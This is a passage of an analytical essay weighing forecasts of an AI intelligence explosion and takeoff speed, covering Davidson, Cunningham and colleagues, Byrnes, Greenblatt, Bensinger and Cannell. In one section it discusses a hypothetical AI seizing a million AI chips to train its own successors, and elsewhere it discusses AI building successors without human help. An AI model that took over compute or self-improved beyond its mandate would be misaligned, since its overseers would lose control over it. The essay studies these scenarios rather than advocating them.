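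If each generation takes three months, and the first adds one doubling, the second 1.5, the third 2.25 and so on, software doubles about 49 times in two years. Growth this fast would be as alarming as anything in Eth and Davidson's report, even though the curve never becomes vertical. Ord's result is a good reason not to believe the infinities in these models, such as the one at 15 months in the table above or the one that accelerating horizons produced at 40 months, but a much weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff.

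### How far software could improve

Physical limits must eventually bring r down to zero, so the size of an explosion depends on how far away those limits are. Eth and Davidson draw on biology to argue that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible. Likewise, it would be a coincidence if the first AI able to automate research were already close to those limits.

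This argument uses human evolution as evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level, whereas the hominin analogy used it as evidence of sudden change. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how far beyond that level intelligence can go. Eth and Davidson add that people vary widely in ability and that humanity keeps gaining from larger populations, specialisation and culture. Those gains don't require better brains, so they are poor evidence about the limits of a single mind, though better evidence about what millions of cooperating copies might do.

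The other biological marker is the efficiency of human learning. Under Cotra's assumption about the brain, a person performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. If training the first fully automated AI researcher took 10²⁸ FLOP, the human brain would be an existing example of a learner 10,000 times more efficient. Eth and Davidson expect a gap of orders of magnitude but don't give an exact figure.

Davidson and Tom Houlden used the same marker in a follow-up report later in 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assumed that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI had automated AI research. Part of that improvement would match human learning, and the rest would go beyond it. To estimate the second part, Davidson interviewed people about ways to beat the brain's efficiency, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the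 results. He called these estimates especially speculative. When a reader complained that the range was too narrow, he said it was fair to want a much wider one, with more weight on very dramatic explosions.

Comparing AI with a human lifetime also leaves out the natural selection that made humans good learners. Humans learn using 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime, so an efficient learning method exists, but we can't tell from this how much research it would take to find one. That search could take an enormous amount of computation, based on the figures in Cotra's genome and evolution anchors. An explosion might therefore stop well short of the brain's efficiency.

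Davidson and Houlden also assumed that automation would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, and that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, three years of progress is about 3 OOMs, half the distance to their nearest limit. Ten years is about 10 OOMs, which is beyond the nearest limit but well short of the farthest. The biological marker therefore matters much more to the second probability than to the first.

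### Research taste, measured in people

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model divides the automation of AI research into stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste, which is the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments and learn the right lessons from them. An intelligence explosion may follow. The group considered forecasts based on the brain's computation, like Cotra's, but used the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate when coding would be automated.

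Better research taste, meaning skill at choosing valuable experiments, can make up for a shortage of chips. If a company can run only 1,000 experiments a month, doubling the value of the average experiment helps as much as doubling the number of chips. So an AI with far better taste than any person could keep progress accelerating even if extra coders had become almost useless.

The model extrapolates from human researchers to estimate how much better an AI's taste in choosing experiments could get. It assumes that the value of taste grows exponentially with the number of standard deviations above the human median. It counts a researcher three standard deviations above the median as 3.7 times as good as the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 1.55. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would then be 3.7³, or about 50, times as good as the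 median researcher at choosing experiments.

One reader of the forecast did not know whether that was true, and nobody else can know either, because no researcher nine standard deviations above the median has ever lived. The same reader suspected that 3.7 was too low even for humans, since the best researchers also set the direction for everyone around them. If the figure were 10, an AI at nine standard deviations would be 1,000 times as good as the median researcher, rather than 50 times.

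Davidson's calculation from brain size and IQ also extrapolated beyond the range of living people. The AI Futures version at least uses a measure close to the relevant skill, and it doesn't depend on any claim about chimpanzees or how quickly humans came to differ from them. But it places AI on a human scale, and an AI could be excellent at predicting which experiments will work while being unable to tell which questions matter.

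### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Full automation isn't necessary for AI research to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI capabilities would speed up by itself if companies hired nobody, bought no chips and simply used each new model to build the next. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if

r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

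They took r to be about 1, because algorithms had improved roughly threefold a year while staff and chips had also roughly tripled. They measured capability with Epoch's index. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The condition is met if one extra point on the index adds 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

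The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives

ln(4)/16 ≈ 9% per point

Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a speed-up of nearly twelve times. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which is equivalent to only 2 to 4% per point. An engineer's speed-up also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research needs compute as well as labour.

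Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough is reasonable, but different estimates could reverse it. The threefold rate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, and they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all software improvements together. If the newer estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the bar falls to about 7% per point, which a 9% gain would clear. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the bar is higher. There is no public figure for how much companies spend on this kind of computing, so it is hard to say which correction is larger.

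The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

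Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Epoch's index, which measures outcomes, had risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI was making researchers several times more productive during that time, either ideas were getting harder to find about as fast, or other inputs such as compute were limiting research. The model allows for both, and either would make an imminent explosion less likely.

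AI could also speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose half of training time depends on code that AI can optimise and half on something it can't improve. Making the first half ten times faster speeds up training by a factor of 1.8, and eliminating it entirely would only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt because it stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other half. They expect growth spurts more in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than in designing new kinds of network.

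For the same reason, they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could rapidly get better at mathematics, programming and its own optimisation while the rest of the economy changes little. But they say a narrow advance could spread. A system optimising only for benchmark scores might discover a much more efficient learning method, perhaps one that lets models update their parameters while in use. Byrnes had named the lack of such updating as a major difference between AI and people.

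Companies will keep buying chips, and better AI brings in the money to pay for them. This makes acceleration more likely than in a software-only model, but earning revenue and building data centres is slower than improving software and easier to interrupt. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasts of acceleration can therefore differ from forecasts of automation. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without help. His forecast could be consistent with the other two, because an AI that can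 build its successor will speed up progress only briefly if r is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, and they use no figures about brains, evolution or the spread of human ability. They propose measuring how much each new model adds to research instead of deriving it from a theory. A randomised trial could do this by giving successive models to comparable research teams and timing their work from first idea to finished result.

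## Byrnes's case for an undiscovered simple core of intelligence

The forecasts since 2020 rest mostly on measurements of language models. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who answered Pope by imagining a designer returning to humans after 100,000 years, expects a different kind of AI to cause the takeoff, so those measurements are of little use to him in predicting it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he defends a scenario that he says most of his colleagues now laugh at, in which a small team turns a system hardly anyone has heard of into superintelligence within two years, using very little compute. ("Foom" is an old nickname for a takeoff of this kind.) He thinks more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him, because they expect language models to improve smoothly until they reach superintelligence.

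Byrnes still uses the hominin analogy openly, as one step in a longer argument about the brain.

### From one brain design to a missing algorithm

The brain's learning method has to fit in the genome. The genome holds about six billion bits and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, or roughly 16,000 connections per bit. That is too few bits to list the connections, so genes can only specify a way of learning them, along with some starting conditions. Byrnes thinks the most important part of the brain is the cortex, its folded outer layer. He describes it as 100 million repeating units that each have about six layers of neurons, start with random connections, and learn in more or less the same way.

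Byrnes then argues that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, so there was little time to add complicated machinery to the brain. Yet humans, without any change to their brain design, went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a compact method that lets a mind work out unfamiliar subjects for itself. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but they contradict each other, and people have built only toy simulations from them. Byrnes infers that nobody has a correct and complete theory, because such a theory would let somebody build a simulation that could run a company.

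The last step in Byrnes's argument is that language models don't have this core either. He pointed out in 2025 that no AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, while groups of people can do this without help from any outside intelligence. He expects that more data, more reinforcement learning and better software around the models will never close this gap. He says he won't argue for this claim, although the rest of his argument depends on it.

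The genome does not support that last step. The program that trains a language model is also far shorter than 750 million bytes, so the genome's size does not show whether we have already found a short learning method like the brain's. One reader made a related objection, quoting the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's claim that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another reader, who had modelled deeper parts of the brain, thought the cortex did roughly what a transformer does, and that language models were more likely to be missing something like those deeper parts. If so, developers could add the missing parts to a language model without starting again.

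The step from chimpanzees to humans is a difficulty for Byrnes too. Chimpanzees have the same kind of layered cortex, so if the cortex is the key to intelligence, they have most of what is needed, yet they never took up farming. Something else must have made the difference, whether size, culture or a small change to the method. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, because it suggests that a small step separates an irrelevant system from a dominant one. But the long wait between the first members of our species and the first farms, which was also a problem for Pope's account, suggests that such a step may not have large effects quickly. An AI would think faster and could read what people have already worked out, so it wouldn't need as long, but we can't tell from the human case how much less time it would need.

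Christiano had objected that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, but the suitcase is a weak example because nobody had spent billions of dollars trying to improve it. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is a better example because it carries a million-dollar prize and many brilliant people have worked on it, yet its proof may turn out to be short.

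### Two years from obscurity to superintelligence

Byrnes measures the takeoff from the point where the new method first does something impressive that language models can't do. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, so a team of fifteen could finish in two years. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same stage. He wouldn't rule out a single training run that reaches both the first impressive result and superintelligence in the same week.

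He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In Eth and Davidson's intelligence explosion, recalcitrance rises but optimisation power rises faster. Byrnes thinks that the new kind of AI will be easy to improve until it is well past the human level, so a handful of people would be enough to get it there. He also differs from Yudkowsky, who put more weight on AI redesigning itself. Byrnes replies that an AI good enough to do that would already be good at everything else, so the critical part would be over.

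Byrnes also guesses that training such a system from scratch will take a thousandth of the compute that companies were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a fiftieth of the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, by Cotra's figures. Ten high-end AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would need a little over three weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that, and governments would have little hope of keeping track of them.

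Byrnes bases the figure on his own opinions about what the brain computes, which he sets out elsewhere. He is much less definite about when this will happen. He says "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, and adds that nobody knows.

### Why he thinks language models are a poor guide

Byrnes thinks language models became useful gradually, over several years and at great expense, because they learn by imitation, so their history may not show that the next kind of AI will develop the same way. A model trained on examples of people writing X in situation Y will write X in situation Y. This easily gives it a great deal of human ability long before it could have worked any of it out itself. The ability becomes harder to extend once the model reaches the limits of what people know, so the useful stage comes early and lasts a long time.

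People don't learn by imitation the way language models do. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?" instead of starting to repeat it in similar situations. Byrnes's best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created together at school, though nobody had ever shown them a grammatical language. A language model trained on text without any grammar would never produce grammar. One reader cited a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which simulated agents, with no text to learn from, developed a simple code for telling each other what to do. That weakens the claim that only brains can invent a language, but it also fits Byrnes's distinction, because the agents weren't imitating anyone.

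An AI that doesn't learn by imitation has to develop all of its abilities itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far above every human takes very little more. A brain-like AI would be useless for intellectual work until it could handle language and ideas better than the language models already on sale. By then, he argues, it would have nearly everything it needed to be superhuman. Its developers might never sell a weak version, because they would rather spend another month improving it.

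If Byrnes is right, a continued smooth rise in Epoch's index and METR's horizons is evidence neither for nor against the takeoff he expects. He predicts that the dangerous method will look unimpressive until a year or two before the end, but it would also look unimpressive if it were never going to work.

### Scientific ability as a single package

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used human evolution in a similar way two years earlier. His *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and abstract mathematics, even though evolution never selected for either. Brains evolved to solve other problems, and the solution happened to work for all the sciences at once. Bensinger expects an AI with the same sort of generality to far surpass human scientists immediately or very soon. He calls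 such an AI "STEM-level AGI", which his follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), defines as AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do.

Bensinger expects such a short stay at the human level mostly because people are so bad at science. We can barely multiply two small numbers in our heads, and mathematicians have taken decades to make technically simple advances. Evolution never optimised the brain for such work, while engineers can optimise an AI for it directly. An AI could also be faster or run on more hardware, and Bensinger thinks any one of several such advantages would be enough to keep it from staying near the human level.

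Christiano had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He expected developers who aim at useful abilities to get weak versions of them early. Computers have had most of Bensinger's advantages for decades. They were faster than people at arithmetic and easy to copy long before they could do any science, so no single advantage was enough. Each could instead make up for weaknesses elsewhere and let AI become useful while its reasoning was still poor, which is roughly what happened with language models.

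Bensinger's example of a sudden overtaking is Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within a year. But professionals are only the top of the human range, and AI Impacts had found that programs took decades to cross the whole range.

He made a testable prediction that no AI would match smart humans across all the work of a hard science until somebody had built a general reasoner. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle this, because proving theorems is only part of what mathematicians do. But for several years, models have been better than most people at some scientific tasks and much worse at others. Bensinger can answer that these models aren't yet STEM-level AGI, in which case the short period at human level hasn't started.

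Yudkowsky and Soares returned to human origins in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", opens with a parable in which gods compete on behalf of tigers, redwoods and other forms of life. About two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that the game is almost won, and the others can't see why. The chapter also discusses whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, according to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*. The parable makes the same point as Byrnes, that a decisive advantage can look unimpressive beforehand. But it adds no evidence to the original analogy, because a reader who thinks culture made the difference can accept all of it.

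### Whether a weak version would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He allowed that language models might not reach superintelligence, but he thought that any new method would also arrive gradually, because somebody would have a worse version of it first.

Greenblatt pointed out that language models also have a simple core. A 30-page guide could explain much of how they work, yet getting from the basic idea to the models of 2025 took many years of research. He thought the brain looked more complicated than a language model, so he saw no reason for a brain-like method to need less work. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that the long series of improvements to language models is partly a myth. He thinks the real part comes from their dependence on huge amounts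 of data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like AI wouldn't share.

Greenblatt also expected developers to combine the new method with imitation. People may not learn by copying text, but he thought an artificial brain could probably get some benefit from 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human writing. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of underlying ability. Byrnes asked him to imagine a module in Alice's head that made her say whatever Bob would say. Byrnes thought the module would get in the way of her understanding. She does benefit from predicting what Bob would say, but she can do that without saying it herself. Greenblatt replied that it doesn't matter whether we call this prediction or imitation, as long as human data helps the system move more smoothly through the human range of ability.

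Greenblatt has the better argument on this point. Developers can modify the brain's method, and they have a strong commercial reason to try every way of combining it with imitation. Byrnes would need to show that imitation does harm in every combination, but his example covers only the crudest one.

They also disagreed about AlphaZero. Greenblatt estimated from the training records of a closely related program that ten times as much compute raised its skill by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expected a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations near the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take 4.6 orders of magnitude more compute,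 a factor of nearly 40,000.

Those numbers don't necessarily mean a slow takeoff. If the first working system runs on ten chips and a company owns 100,000, it can increase the system's compute ten-thousandfold as soon as it decides to. Greenblatt replies that well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody would have a version a thousand times less efficient running in a large data centre, where it could already automate much of AI research. The new method would therefore arrive earlier and in a weaker form, and progress would depend on slowly making it more efficient.

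Byrnes argues that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck, and he can't see what it would be. The bottleneck would have to let the system do impressive things while keeping it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt's candidate, the gradual improvement of an inefficient algorithm, meets this condition, and it is also how language models developed. Byrnes thinks that once people understand the brain in outline, they will quickly get the details from 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. That is possible, but the papers haven't helped much so far.

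One reader also argued that natural selection can only make small changes that are each useful at the time, so the brain's method must consist of many parts that help individually, and researchers should be able to find weak versions along the way. Another replied that this depends on how the researchers work. Someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers originally developed it from cruder engines. The same reader suggested that rat brains might already use all the important ideas. Enlarging the brain would then have required evolutionary changes to things such as its blood supply, whereas a researcher could enlarge an AI system by changing one number and buying more chips.

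Byrnes said that none of this affected his claim, which concerns only the distance between the first impressive system and superintelligence. A half-finished brain may well be useful to a rat, but he doubts it would be useful to a company that can already rent a language model. This is a sound reply to the argument from evolution, but it depends on language models staying ahead of every partial version of the new method at every task. A partial version might well be better at some tasks, such as controlling robots. Byrnes allows for that, and thinks such a system could earn money in robotics without anybody recognising it as a path to superintelligence.

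Greenblatt expected a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. His range overlaps with Byrnes's, but they disagree much more about whether the world would see takeoff coming and who would be able to bring it about.

### Cannell's efficient brains

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and deep learning, argues that no great method remains undiscovered. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) calls the human brain a standard primate brain, scaled up a bit and trained for longer. Like Vinding and Pope, he credits the jump in human power to culture. In his version, language joined brains together, which he thinks can happen only once.

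Much of Cannell's case concerns efficiency. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, only about 30 times the theoretical minimum for erasing a single bit at body temperature. He considers this too little energy for a reliable conventional computer, because each operation involves reading a value, multiplying it and writing the result. He argues that improving one property by that much would mean giving up a lot of something else, such as size or speed, though he doesn't claim that brains are perfect.

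On software, he says that evolution tried out designs for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distant lineages, and that researchers then rediscovered the same solutions as neural networks. Both searches would have had to miss a method that is suddenly better by many orders of magnitude.

Byrnes can accept nearly all of this, because the takeoff he describes doesn't require anything more efficient than a brain. His argument requires only that language models be much less efficient than brains, and his evidence is that they read tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of text and still can't do everything a person can. So he and Cannell disagree about whether developers have already copied the brain's method, and their estimates of compute reflect this. The last column assumes the same ten chips as before.

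| | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on ten chips |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI | 2 × 10²² | about 3 weeks |
| Human brain to age 32, on Cotra's figures | 10²⁴ | 3 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 60 years |
| Cannell's range for human-level AI | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 3 to 300 years |

Cannell used his range to argue for a limit on how fast an AI could improve itself. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips. An AI that seized a million of them could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day, so at the top of his range it would need more than a day to train one successor, and each further generation would need perhaps ten times more. If Byrnes's figure is right, the same chips could train a successor in 20 seconds, so the limit holds only if Cannell is right about the software. He says that a fast takeoff is possible but unlikely, and that he would take it more seriously if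 human-level AI turned out to need compute near the bottom of his range.

One reader raised a serious objection to Cannell's essay. If animal brains are also close to the best design available, the same reasoning applied to apes a few million years ago would have predicted that no species was about to far surpass the others. Cannell has to answer that culture made the difference, which may well be correct. But culture is separate from the efficiency of individual brains, so a sudden change was possible even though brains were already efficient. To rule out another sudden change, he has to show that AI can't find a new way of combining minds, and for that he relies mostly on the claim that the transition happens only once.

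### Byrnes after the coding agents

In February 2026, Byrnes gave a long interview to a programmer who had almost stopped reading his own code and who said he would keep paying for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, even at $20,000 a month. Byrnes hadn't installed a coding agent himself. He used language models for small scripts and believed what others told him about the agents. He said that if someone had made him predict earlier what the models could do, he would probably have underestimated them.

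Byrnes withdrew his earlier claim that language models would plateau. He now thought "plateau" was the wrong word, since they could keep improving as chess programs do and still never match people in some respects. He hadn't changed his mind about the main point. People started with no mathematics, science or industry and invented all of it without anyone giving them training data. He didn't think millions of language models would do the same if they spent thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world to play in.

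Byrnes's explanation was still that a model can't spend months building one new concept on another when those concepts exist only in its context window. He doubts that training models on their own output, as some of his readers have proposed, works for long.

In the simplest version, a model trains on a large, unfiltered sample of its own text and learns nothing, because it already predicts that text as well as possible. If it favours its more likely answers when it writes the sample, training only makes those answers more likely. Suppose it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and each round of sampling and retraining squares the odds between them. The first answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not the answer is right.

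A model that trains on its own ideas must first separate the good ones from the bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a checker can do this. In other fields, Byrnes expects models to reinforce their mistakes and gradually get worse. Readers have replied that agents could run experiments, review each other's work and write textbooks for the next model, much as scientists do. Nobody has shown whether this works over many rounds without human help.

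He also thought that reinforcement learning had added less than it seemed to. He cited research in which models trained this way rarely found an answer that the original model wouldn't have found within a thousand attempts. Choosing one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, far less than a model gets from text. He acknowledged that outside researchers might not know the companies' best methods. Astra's later proof about Erdős's 1931 question is hard to describe as imitation in any ordinary sense. But Astra had a computer to check every step, and Byrnes stresses that people invented mathematics without one.

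Some of his examples would make practical tests. He guessed that Claude Code would be worse than he was at a strange programming language that he had spent a year inventing and never put online. He also expected that a language model without reinforcement learning would do badly with an oddly shaped robot body, even after a month of practice. Success at either would be some evidence against his view, though failure would only be consistent with it. But he also holds that a model can solve a problem because it more or less knows the answer already, where a person would figure it out, so he could explain away almost any single success. It would be much harder to explain away a model that built a new field of knowledge over months, with no new human data and nothing to check its work.

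Byrnes's argument from the brain for an undiscovered core would fail if neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns and a program using the same method needed as much data and compute as a transformer. Byrnes hopes nobody discovers that method soon. He has ideas about what it might be, but when the interviewer asked, he declined to give details because he doesn't think the world is ready for them. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in 2021 for not saying what GPT-style systems lacked. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important part of either man's case.
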